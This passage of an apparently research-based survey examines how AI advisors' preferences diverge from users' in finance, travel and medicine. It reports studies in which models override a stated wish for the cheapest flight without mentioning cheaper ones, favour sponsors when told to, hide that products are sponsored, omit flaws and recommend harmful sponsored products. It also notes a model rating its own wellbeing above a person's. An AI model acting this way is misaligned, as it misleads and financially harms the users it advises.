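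This restriction lets an observer infer part of the AI's ranking. Suppose the AI recommends *y* from a short menu and *x* from a longer menu that contains the short one. Its reading of the short menu must have included *y*, so its reading of the longer menu did too. Since it recommended *x* from the longer menu, it ranks *x* above *y*. The "no shifted cycles" condition rules out cycles among these inferences, such as *x* above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*. Kops and Tsakas prove that a set of recommendations fits their model exactly when it meets this condition. They also prove that an observer can learn nothing about the AI's ranking from its recommendations beyond these inferences and what follows from chaining them together.

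That can be very little. In their example, the user ranks three options *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, and the AI's recommendations meet the condition. But those recommendations fit any AI ranking that puts *x* above *y*, so *z* could be the AI's favourite, its least favourite or in between.

Suppose the saver ranks a savings account above a bond fund, and the bond fund above a certificate from her credit union. Her advisor doesn't recognise the certificate and mistakes it for the bond fund. It recommends the account whenever she offers it as an option, and otherwise the bond fund, so it picks her favourite whenever she offers two or more options. But it has never considered the certificate, so its recommendations don't show where it would rank one. If an update taught it what certificates are, it might start recommending them over everything else.

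Kops and Tsakas show that under a stronger assumption, double monotonicity, the recommendations identify both the AI's full ranking and its reading of every menu. Double monotonicity adds the converse of the original restriction, so if the AI's reading of one menu contains its reading of another, the first menu must contain the second. The saver's advisor violates this assumption because it reads "certificate" and "bond fund" as the same thing.

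Double monotonicity is a restrictive assumption. Kops and Tsakas prove that it allows only misreadings that relabel the options one for one. An advisor could consistently mistake stocks for bonds and bonds for stocks, but it could not overlook an option, merge two options or add one. Even their own example of the political science paper violates this assumption. For most real misunderstandings, the ranking can therefore be only partly recovered.

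The theory suggests an easy check, which is to ask about each option separately. If the saver asked only about the certificate and received advice about the bond fund, she would know that her advisor had confused the two.

### Estimating a language model's utilities

Kops and Tsakas assume that the AI always gives the same recommendation for the same menu. Language models often don't, so researchers who want to measure a model's preferences ask it the same question many times and fit a statistical model to the answers.

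*Utility Engineering* measured models' preferences among 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers described two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, usually asking ten times. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some of them. After each round, they chose new pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and that they had compared least.

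They then assumed that a model's utility for each outcome varies from one answer to the next around a fixed average μ, with variance σ². If the variation follows a normal distribution and is independent between outcomes, the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best match the observed choices, and the researchers test them on pairs left out of the fitting.

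The fit improved with model size. In the largest of the 23 models tested, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences. When asked an open-ended question, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

The most widely discussed results were exchange rates. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives saved in different countries, fitted a curve for each country, and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a life in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American.

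The method infers how strong a preference is from how consistently the model chooses, but a consistent choice can reflect a weak preference. Almost anyone would choose $101 over $100 every time, although the extra dollar hardly matters. Gambles offer a partial check, as they did for the patient. A 50% chance of $100 should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models came closer to this ideal.

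### Do the estimates survive a change of question?

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that results like the exchange rates depend heavily on how the question is asked. When GPT-4o compared lives in the same countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way, it valued them unequally, as before. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. In other surveys, changes as small as reversing the order of the answer options often shifted models' answers by more than a typical difference between countries.

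*Utility Engineering* had already tested some changes to the questions. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed largely the same when the questions were translated into six other languages, given typing errors or relabelled options, or buried in pages of computer code. But every version still forced a choice, so these checks do not address the objection about the neutral option.

People ask for advice through both forced-choice and open questions, so neither format is simply the right one for a test. When a user demands a single recommendation, any slight leaning the model has will decide the answer, whereas an open question lets the model say that either option would be fine. To find out whether "no preference" reflects real indifference, a tester can make one option better and see when the answer changes. Someone who is truly indifferent between two charities will switch to whichever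 offers a small extra benefit, but someone hiding a preference out of tact may not.

In an example from an appendix to *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o chose between a car and different amounts of money. When the amount was $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. *Utility Engineering* concludes that models answer with a fixed letter when they are indifferent, and that averaging over both orders correctly turns this habit into a 50–50 preference. This is supported by the finding that averaging made the fitted utilities predict other choices much better.

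*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) shows that a model can split its choices evenly without being neutral. If a model always picks the first option regardless of content, reversing the options in half the trials will make it choose each one 50% of the time. Won and colleagues put 18 dilemmas to nine models, 40 times each. With a tight limit on its output, DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly gave the same letter in both orders for all 18 dilemmas, so it looked almost perfectly neutral. When they let it reason first, this happened for only 22% of the dilemmas, and its score rose from 0.06 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 (evenly split choices) to 1 (completely one-sided choices).

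If the model had picked the same letter each time because it was indifferent, its choices should have stayed balanced when it was given room to reason. A 50% result is therefore weak evidence of indifference until the tester has checked whether the model was responding to the options. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of questions on which the model always picks the same letter. Wang and colleagues instead estimated each model's tendency to pick the option in one position separately from its preferences.

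A deeper objection is that there may be no single ranking to estimate. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models with downloadable weights compare every pair in sets of 50 jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. If a model has one ranking plus random noise of the same kind for every item, and it usually picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, it should pick *x* over *z* at least as often as it makes either of those choices. All seven models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

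The rule is stricter than *Utility Engineering* requires, because that paper lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others, which can produce some of the same violations. Unequal noise cannot produce a cycle of preferences, but Chawla and colleagues found cycles too. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

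Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one of them each time it answers. A statistical model built on this idea often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. For the moral dilemmas, it needed one ranking for Gemma 4 31B, nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and between two and three for humans. For the jokes, it needed about three for Gemma 4 31B.

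These findings are compatible with the 94% accuracy that Zhou and Ackerman obtained from single rankings of outcomes, because one ranking can predict most choices well and still fail on pairs that the model ranks nearly equal. Chawla and colleagues also tested fairly small models, and circular preferences become rarer in more capable ones. But two medical treatments could be nearly tied in the advisor's rankings and far apart in the patient's. Her outcome may then depend on which ranking shaped the one answer she received, and an average over thousands of answers would not reveal this.

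### How large is the gap?

Once a tester has reasonably stable estimates, they can measure how far an advisor's preferences are from a user's in several ways. The simplest is the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which the advisor recommends what the user would choose with the same information. It requires knowing the user's choices but not her utilities. However, it treats every disagreement as equally important.

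Rank distance compares whole rankings. A common version, Kendall's tau, takes the number of pairs of outcomes that the two parties rank in the same order, subtracts the number they rank in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. If the saver ranks four investments and her advisor swaps her top two, five of the six pairs match and one does not, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. An advisor that swapped her bottom two would also score 0.67, but it would still recommend her favourite.

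Rank measures suit broad comparisons. Wang and colleagues used a related one, Spearman's correlation, to compare models with each other. The correlation was typically about 0.79 for the kinds of question that models preferred to answer, and 0.5 to 0.6 for the kinds of work they preferred. But rankings don't show how strong each preference is, so the advisor that undervalued the saver's safe $10,300 would score a perfect tau of 1 even though it recommended the wrong investment.

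A third approach estimates a parameter, such as risk aversion or the weight a model gives to a sponsor's profit. In a standard model of investment, the best share of savings to put in stocks is the expected extra return on stocks divided by the product of the investor's risk aversion and the variance of returns. If the extra return is 4% a year and the variance is 0.04, the best share is 1 divided by risk aversion. A saver with a risk aversion of 2.5 should therefore put 0.4 of her savings in stocks. An advisor whose advice reflects a risk aversion of 2 will recommend 0.5, which is the bias of 0.1 from the earlier example.

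A parameter can be used to predict advice on questions nobody has asked yet, and it shows what kind of difference there is. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Buchanan and Foster in which every model tested was averse to risk, but to very different degrees, so the choice of model could matter to an investor. But the size of a parameter gap can mislead. If the saver's risk aversion were 5 and her advisor's 4.5, the gap would again be 0.5, but the recommended shares would be 0.2 and about 0.22, a bias only about a fifth as large as before.

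Welfare loss is the most direct measure of what the user cares about, which is how much worse off she is, by her own utility function, for following the advice. It can rank advisors differently from the agreement rate. Suppose one advisor makes 100 recommendations and gets 30 wrong by the user's standards, each costing her $1. Another also makes 100 and gets 2 wrong, each costing her $1,000. The second advisor has the higher agreement rate (98% against 70%) but causes the larger loss ($2,000 against $30).

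Computing a welfare loss requires knowing the user's utilities, which she may find hard to state. The loss also combines the effects of different preferences with those of factual mistakes, unless the tester fixes the probabilities as in the switching test. And it depends on which questions people ask, even when the advisor's preferences stay the same. Advisor A, whose switching point is 0.6, misadvises patients with the same values as the first patient only when their chance of success is between 0.6 and 0.8. If these patients' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, A agrees with them 80% of the time and their average loss is 2 points of utility. If all their chances lie between 0.6 and 0.8, A never agrees with them and their average loss is 10 points.

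A tester therefore needs to know the switching point to predict what an advisor will recommend, and the stakes and mix of real questions to judge how much harm the advisor will do. Rare, costly disagreements are easy to miss. If an advisor goes wrong in 2% of decisions, a tester who tries 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no errors (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Testing high-stakes decisions more heavily makes it more likely that the $1,000 mistakes will turn up before a user loses money. Weighting the results by how often each kind of decision occurs then corrects for the uneven sampling.

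## How do preferences diverge when nobody pays the AI to favour an option?

An AI advisor's preferences can differ from its user's even when no sponsor gains from the difference. The simplest cause is that many people receive the same advice. Suppose three savers' ideal stock shares are 20%, 50% and 80%, and an advisor tells all three to hold 50%. Its bias is +0.3 for the most cautious saver, 0 for the middle one and −0.3 for the boldest. The average bias is zero, but if each saver's loss is the square of the bias, the cautious and bold savers each lose 0.09 and the mean loss is 0.06.

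No other single recommendation would do better. If the advisor recommends *d* to everyone, the mean loss is

(*d* − *m*)² + the variance of the ideal shares,

where *m* is the savers' average ideal share. Setting *d* equal to *m* removes the first term, but the variance of 0.06 remains. An auditor who averaged the bias over all users would conclude that this advisor had none.

The advisor can reduce the remaining loss only by treating the savers differently. If it moved halfway from 50% towards each saver's ideal, it would recommend 35%, 50% and 65%, and the mean loss would fall by three quarters, to 0.015. But it would need to know something about each saver to do this. A saver may be unable to tell the advisor what she wants, and it may draw the wrong conclusions from whatever else it knows about her.

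### One default for many people

*Human AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models how people respond to an AI's default answer. People with common preferences accept it because the mismatch is too small to justify the effort of explaining themselves. People with less common preferences give the AI more information, and those with the most unusual ones do the task without the AI. Suppose an AI advises savers to hold a share of 0.5, and the effort of explaining is equivalent to a loss of 0.04. A saver whose ideal share is 0.4 will accept the advice and lose 0.01, but one whose ideal is 0.2 will explain herself to avoid losing 0.09.

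The paper proves that what people produce with the AI is less distinctive than what they would have produced alone. Results therefore vary less across the population than preferences do, and training new models on AI-generated content makes this worse. The theory describes people who know what they want, whereas a saver who asks for advice because she doesn't know her ideal share can't tell how far the default is from it.

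Different models have different default preferences. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, asked three models from 2024 to imagine being an individual investor and fill in a risk questionnaire from the broker Charles Schwab, 100 times each. GPT-4o answered as a moderately aggressive investor, with an average risk score of 24.7. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 answered as moderate investors, averaging 20.0 and 19.7. But a single phrase in the prompt could change these scores substantially. When the prompt described a risk-averse person, all three models scored around 10, and when it described a risk-seeking person, they scored between 34 and 39.

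A model may behave differently when it advises an investor than when it plays one, just as ChatGPT-5.5 gave away far more of the lottery prize when asked directly than when it advised people in a chat. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) tested advice itself by having GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each choose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks for the same 1,000 fictional clients, five times per client. All three models agreed on 72.9% of the clients. GPT and Gemini agreed on 94.2%, so most of the disagreements involved Claude, which chose a riskier portfolio than GPT for 253 clients and a safer one for three. Each model gave the same answer all five times for at least 83% of the clients, so random variation does not explain the pattern.

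The models also differed in how they adjusted risk to a client's savings goal. With other details equal, GPT and Gemini recommended much safer portfolios to clients saving for education than to those saving for retirement, while Claude recommended riskier ones. A parent who asked only one model about a college fund could not tell that the advice depended on the model.

The advice seems to depend less on the user's country than on her choice of model. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* gave leading models the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, using each country's language. The models' explanations mentioned local conditions, but their advice hardly changed between countries. It was closer to conventional guidance for retail investors than to academic finance, which suggests that the default comes from the most common kind of financial writing in the training text.

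A default can still improve on what people do unaided. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had 1,000 American adults write prompts asking for advice on spending and investing. They gave the prompts to GPT-5.2 and simulated people following its answers for a lifetime. Virtually all of the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and nearly all held stocks, mostly in diversified funds. This behaviour is closer to the recommendations of economic theory than what the respondents were actually doing.

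However, the advice also implied unusual patience. A standard economic model can reproduce it only by assuming that people care about future spending much more than most seem to. Someone with ordinary patience who followed the advice would save more than suits her. The simulation can show that she would be richer at 60, but not that she would consider the extra wealth worth the spending she gave up.

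### Relying on one answer

Most models adjust their investment advice to the client, but they rely heavily on the client's self-described risk tolerance. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four GPT models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investment products, then fitted simple statistical models to predict each allocation from the client's characteristics. For most of the GPT models, self-described risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and investment timeline carried much less, and income carried very little.

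Risk tolerance in this sense is a willingness to take risks, which Cho and colleagues distinguish from the capacity to take them. That capacity depends on things like wealth and how soon the client needs the money. Two clients may describe themselves as equally willing to take risks even though one has a secure pension and the other needs her savings for a house in two years. An advisor that responds mainly to their descriptions will recommend similar portfolios to both. This is the three savers' problem on a smaller scale, because everyone who gives the same description receives nearly the same advice.

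Ross and Lo argue that a client's portfolio should depend on more than one answer, though they don't claim to know the right portfolio for any client. Their most capable model, GPT-5.4, spread its weight more widely across the answers. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* found that the client's time horizon strongly affected all three models' advice, while her income and goals had smaller effects. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues examined 32 models' recommendations for 64 investor profiles and judged them generally suitable. Newer models therefore seem to take some account of capacity, meaning how much a client can afford to lose. But *One Advisor for the Whole World?* found that even when the prompt stated a household's balance sheet, which determines this capacity, models failed to use it.

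Relying on one answer is more of a problem because people's answers can change. A US survey asked households in 2007 and again in 2009 which of four statements best described the financial risk they were willing to take, from "substantial" to none. Among households where the same person answered both times, 41% chose a different statement the second time. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, described 800 of these households to seven current models, changing only this answer. Depending on the model, the recommended stock share shifted by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points across all households, and 24 to 35 points among those whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical prompt shifted the recommended share by no more than 4.2 points on average.

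Some people's attitudes may really have changed, because the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys. But the swings were about as large when the researchers used a separate study that had asked the same question twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between.

If part of each answer is noise, the advisor should discount it. Suppose the answer *x* is the client's true attitude plus a random error, and facts such as her age and wealth predict an attitude of *m*. The best linear estimate of her true attitude is then

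*m* + λ(*x* − *m*), where λ = (ρ − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²).

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, which the researchers estimate from the correlation between people's first and second answers, and *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that the facts predict. In the US survey, ρ was 0.47 and *R*² was 0.21, so λ was 0.33. If a client's circumstances predict an answer of 2 on the four-point scale and she answers 3, the best estimate of her attitude is 2.33.

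By this standard, the seven models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. That estimate depends on assumptions about how each model would respond to a perfectly reliable answer, and it shrinks if people's answers are more reliable than the survey suggests. If ρ were 0.8, the advice of six models would still move 30% to 50% too much, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's would be close to the standard.

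An advisor that discounts a client's answer treats the client more like other people, which is how the cautious saver came to lose 0.09. Bakshi and colleagues saw this when they added a note warning the models that answers to the risk question were unreliable. The models then advised clients who had said they would take no financial risk to hold 22% in stocks, up from 4%. The change might be a correction for clients who had answered carelessly, but it overrode those who had meant what they said.

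One clarifying question can distinguish a mistaken answer from a change of mind. In a scripted test, a client gave an answer one level away from her previous one. When asked about it, she said either that she had picked the wrong statement or that she had changed her mind.

| What the advisor does | Change in stock share after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, compared with advising at once |
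|---|---|---|
| Advises at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Reads a warning that answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Asks one clarifying question | 1.9 points | 112% |

The warning made the advice steadier but less responsive to a real change of mind. The question nearly eliminated the mistake while keeping the advice responsive. Real clients' replies will often be less clear than the scripted ones, and an advisor has to notice that there is something to ask about.

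### How human advisors compare

Human financial advisors' own preferences influence their advice. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, surveyed 190 private-banking advisors in Western Europe. Advisors who held more stocks had clients who also held more. An advisor one standard deviation above average had clients about 0.3 standard deviations above average. Because clients might choose like-minded advisors, the researchers also asked all the advisors to pick one of seven portfolios for each of the same ten fictional clients. Advisors whose own portfolios were riskier were more likely to recommend the riskiest options. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, in *Do financial advisors have different beliefs than lay people?*, likewise found that both professional and amateur advisors' recommendations reflected their own characteristics and portfolios.

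An AI has no investments of its own, but its advice can reflect those of a human advisor described in its prompt. Baeckström and Matkovskyy gave ChatGPT and Gemini the same ten clients, sometimes including a human advisor's personal details and holdings in the prompt. Gemini's recommendations of the riskiest portfolios strongly reflected the advisor's holdings when the prompt included these details, but the effect nearly disappeared without them. ChatGPT showed almost no such effect with or without them. A bank that put its advisors' profiles into the prompt could therefore reintroduce a bias it hoped AI would remove.

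Without those details, the models recommended less risk by default than the human advisors did. On a scale from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest), the humans' average recommendation was 3.68, ChatGPT's was 0.19 lower, and Gemini's was 1.15 lower. The published version of the study covers nine models. Most of them were still more cautious than the human advisors and responded less to differences between clients, according to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026). Some newer models recommended more risk than the humans did.

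The models responded strongly to stated risk tolerance but weakly to clients' circumstances. One explanation is that an advisor had to work out the fictional clients' attitude to risk from details such as age, wealth and lifestyle, and models may make less use of these clues than a person would.

The most cautious AI setup would have turned £100,000 into an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 for the average human recommendation. A typical human advisor's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to about £190,300, so a client could pay roughly as much for a human's help as she would lose by following the most cautious AI. King's College London reports that the AI's extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility. This makes its advice harder to defend, even for a very cautious client who might willingly give up £40,000 for steadier returns.

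### Preferences the user never expressed

A traveller asks an AI to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) uses this example to illustrate how an AI can fail its user without having any preferences of its own. As with advisor D and the patient, this is a belief gap, but until someone corrects it, the AI's choices look the same as those of an AI that gives layovers no weight.

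Ellis and Huang tested whether people communicate their preferences better by describing them or by making choices. Their 267 American participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI that would later choose lotteries for them, and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices. Their bonus came from one lottery that either they or the AI had chosen, which gave them a reason to write good instructions. They didn't know that the researchers would compare their new choices with the AI's, so they had no reason to make the two match.

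Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of participants' new choices when given their earlier choices, and 71% when given their written instructions. The difference is small but statistically clear, and two well-chosen earlier choices were enough to match the instructions. With no information about the person, Claude predicted 65%, so its default already suited most people on most questions, and their instructions improved on it by only six percentage points.

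The participants' instructions were limited mostly by how they were written. The researchers had Claude write instructions based on each person's 13 choices, and these predicted 73% of the new choices, about as well as the 13 choices themselves did. Claude's instructions were over six times as long as the participants' and referred to expected value far more often. Most participants left out information that written instructions can convey. Having an AI write the instructions doesn't guarantee an improvement, since those written by GPT-5.4 did no better than the participants' own.

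People with more complicated preferences had the most trouble describing them. Someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, which should not reverse her preference if she maximises expected utility. The experiment could detect up to four departures from expected utility maximisation. Each one a participant showed reduced the accuracy of predictions based on her instructions by 4.1 percentage points, but reduced the accuracy of those based on her choices by only 2.6. Such a participant would have to explain how she treats probabilities, as well as how much risk she likes, to describe her preferences fully.

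Participants also had little idea which method worked better for them. Basing the AI's decisions on their choices worked better for 46% of participants, basing them on their written instructions worked better for 28%, and the two methods tied for the rest. When participants had to pick one method, 56% of those without a tie picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Those who picked their instructions expected them to do better, but on average their choices would have done better.

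When a user's written instructions conflicted with her revealed preferences, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Two advisors with the same information about a user can therefore recommend different things if one gives more weight to her stated preferences and the other to her revealed ones.

### When an opinionated advisor is better

Huang and Ouyang, in *Soft Information, Hard Decisions*, show that when a user can't describe her tastes, an advisor can serve her better by starting from an extreme guess than from a moderate one. In their model, an investor is either an equity type, whose best choice is a number θ₁, or a bond type, whose best choice is θ₀. She doesn't know her type and thinks she is the equity type with probability *p*. The AI puts that probability at *q*. It knows both θ₁ and θ₀ but recommends a single number, *q*θ₁ + (1 −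 *q*)θ₀.

The investor knows *q* and corrects for it as well as she can. But the AI has mixed two unknown numbers into one, so she can't fully separate them. Her remaining loss from the mismatch is

(*p* − *q*)² / (*q*² + (1 − *q*)²).

This is zero when *q* equals *p*, so if she asks for a recommendation straight away, the AI should have the same probability as she does. If they talk first, she learns about her own tastes and *p* changes, but an AI that doesn't remember the conversation keeps its original *q*.

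Suppose the investor starts with a 0.6 probability that she is the equity type, and the conversation reveals her type to her. Her belief then ends at 1 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4. If the AI's starting guess, *q*, is 0.5, her loss is 0.50 whichever type she is. If *q* is 0.6, her expected loss is 0.46. If *q* is 1, the AI always reports θ₁, which is perfect for the equity type but useless otherwise, and her expected loss is 0.40. Huang and Ouyang show more generally that an AI without memory should start with a more extreme guess than the investor's, unless she thinks both types are equally likely.

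Giving the AI a memory helps if it starts with the same guess as the investor, but otherwise it can do harm. Suppose the AI's initial guess is 0.7 and the investor's is 0.5, and the conversation moves hers to 0.7. An AI without memory stays at 0.7 and agrees with her, but one that updates on the same evidence moves to about 0.84, above her guess.

This assumes that the investor knows which way the AI leans. If she doesn't, she can't correct for it, and the extreme guess becomes an ordinary bias. Huang and Ouyang also ran simulations in which GPT-5 played both the advisor and 500 investors, using a questionnaire from the fund company Vanguard to define the right answers. The simulated investors' accuracy rose from 71.3 to 85.4 during the conversation and only to 87.0 after they saw the recommendation, so most of the benefit came from answering questions about themselves. It is unclear whether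 real people would learn as much about their own tastes.

### Inference that overrides a stated wish

Personal data could help with both problems by letting an advisor rely less on a common default or a detailed prompt, but a model can also use the data to give each group its own default. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks in response to women's prompts than men's. To find out why, they took prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added labels such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap in diversified stock funds came from what men and women had written, and the remaining third came from the label alone.

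In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect of wealth. They ran 325,000 trials with 13 models and 32 invented users, who represented every combination of good or bad finances, a senior or junior job, good or poor health, a stable or disrupted life, and a rich or poor neighbourhood. In some trials, the users made identical requests that did not mention money, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". In others, they stated a wish, such as finding the cheapest option. The models recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes. The models could look up the user's profile in some trials and read the user's email in others.

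Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every area where they gave enough valid answers to analyse. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest price gaps, averaging $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT model, looked up the financial information but hardly used it. Its flight gap was only $13, so access to the data does not necessarily produce the effect.

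Blocking the financial part of the profile reduced the flight gaps in capable models to about $20 or less. Blocking other attributes usually left the gaps in place or widened them. Blocking employment details increased GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%, perhaps because the model then relied more on the remaining financial details.

A user who shares her inbox may find it hard to withhold such details. When models could see only the subject lines of emails, none showed a significant gap. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open two emails, it nearly always chose the two about money, and its flight gap was $175. When it had access to the whole inbox, the gap fell to $91, possibly because the other emails diluted the effect of the financial ones.

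A price gap does not by itself show that anyone is worse off. Suppose a flight at a convenient time costs $198 more than the cheapest one. A traveller who would pay up to $250 for the convenience gains the equivalent of $52, while one who would pay only $100 loses $98. Wealthier travellers are more likely to gain, so recommending the expensive flight to them might serve them better than treating everyone alike. Priyanshu and colleagues accept this and say that neither a larger nor a smaller gap is obviously better for users.

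The direction of the adjustments is also inconclusive. Compared with recommendations made without personal data, insurance recommendations rose by $172 a month for wealthy users and fell by only $14 for poorer ones. This looks like upselling, but the default may already have suited people with little money.

A user who asks for the cheapest flight has stated her preference, and recommending a more expensive one conflicts with it. Yet among users who made this request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. Both groups' flights came from the same list, so the model could have recommended much cheaper flights to the wealthy users. In most cases, models that recommended a more expensive flight to these users did not mention that a cheaper one existed.

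This was not true of every model. With the same request, the gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, although Claude had the largest gaps overall. Plainly stating what the user wanted removed most of the gap for these two models. The users were also invented and either clearly rich or clearly struggling, so the effect may look stronger than it would among real people.

The traveller from Melbourne asked for the cheapest flight but did not want the long layover. A wealthy user may have more unspoken exceptions of this kind, which is a possible defence of Gemini. But an advisor can respect these exceptions by listing the cheapest flight first and pointing out what a little more money would buy. If it leaves the cheapest flight out without saying so, the user cannot decide for herself whether to pay more.

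Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that models interpret "cheapest" relative to what the user seems able to afford comfortably. When users gave a maximum price, which leaves less room for interpretation, the gap nearly vanished for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

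## What happens to advice when a sponsor gains from the decision?

Users usually reach an AI advisor through the company that deploys it, called the operator. Before each conversation, the operator gives the model standing instructions, known as a system prompt, which users normally can't see. Operators use these instructions to set the advisor's tone or keep it to certain topics. They can also use them to tell the advisor to favour a sponsor's option in return for payment.

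Suppose a fund company pays the saver's operator a commission in proportion to the share *a* of her savings that she puts in stocks. An advisor that served only her would minimise her loss, (*a* − *w*)². An advisor that also gave weight to the commission would minimise

(*a* − *w*)² − *k* × *a*,

where *k* combines the size of the commission with the weight the advisor gives it. The minimum is at *a* = *w* + *k*/2, so the sponsor has created a bias *b* of *k*/2. If *k* is 0.2, the advisor recommends 0.1 too much in stocks and the saver loses 0.01 by following it. This can happen even if the model had no leaning of its own.

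### Advertising in AI assistants in late 2026

ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that the ads were earning at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported over 100,000 advertisers so far and a total of 89 countries, although The Information counted 83. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

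OpenAI's stated policy is to label ads and keep them out of sensitive conversations, and the company says they do not influence ChatGPT's answers (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a custom language model works out what the user is looking for over several messages, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning ad.

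Google has tested ads in AI Mode, the chatbot version of its search engine. It is also hiring an engineering director to develop ads for its Gemini app, and the job listing describes matching ads to the context of a whole chat (Horne, 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*).

If ChatGPT's ads work as OpenAI describes, they add no bias to its recommendations. In the experiments below, the operator instead asks the advisor itself to favour a sponsor, so the results do not measure the effect of ChatGPT's current ads. The setup is closer to that of a shopping or travel site whose assistant recommends products that earn the site money.

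### Two flights to Mumbai

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this arrangement in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation and on American advertising law to list seven situations in which a sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's. They tested up to 23 models from seven families.

| Situation | Response that favours the sponsor | What the models did |
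|---|---|---|
| The advisor must recommend one of two similar products | Recommend the more expensive, sponsored one | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user asks to buy an unsponsored product | Bring up a sponsored alternative | 31% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and prompt |
| The advisor describes both products | Lie about the sponsored one or flatter it | No lies found, but more favourable descriptions 0% to 97% of the time |
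| The advisor brings up a sponsored product | Leave out that it is sponsored | 65% of the time on average |
| The sponsored product has a flaw, such as a high price | Leave out the flaw | 21% of the time on average |
| The user wants help that the advisor could give itself | Send the user to a sponsored service | All ten models tested tried to help, but seven also promoted the service |
| The sponsor's product is likely to harm the user | Recommend it anyway | Nine of ten models did so at least 60% of the time |

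In the first experiment, the model worked for a flight-booking website and a customer needed to fly from New York to Mumbai. The two available flights had similar schedules, but the unsponsored one cost between $500 and $699 and the sponsored one between $1,200 and $1,500. The sponsoring airlines varied randomly between trials, so bias for or against a particular airline could not explain the results.

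The system prompt had three versions. One told the model to "try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". The other two asked it to prioritise or favour the sponsors. Wu and colleagues worded all three as suggestions so that each model would have to decide how far to follow them. Results did not differ detectably between the versions.

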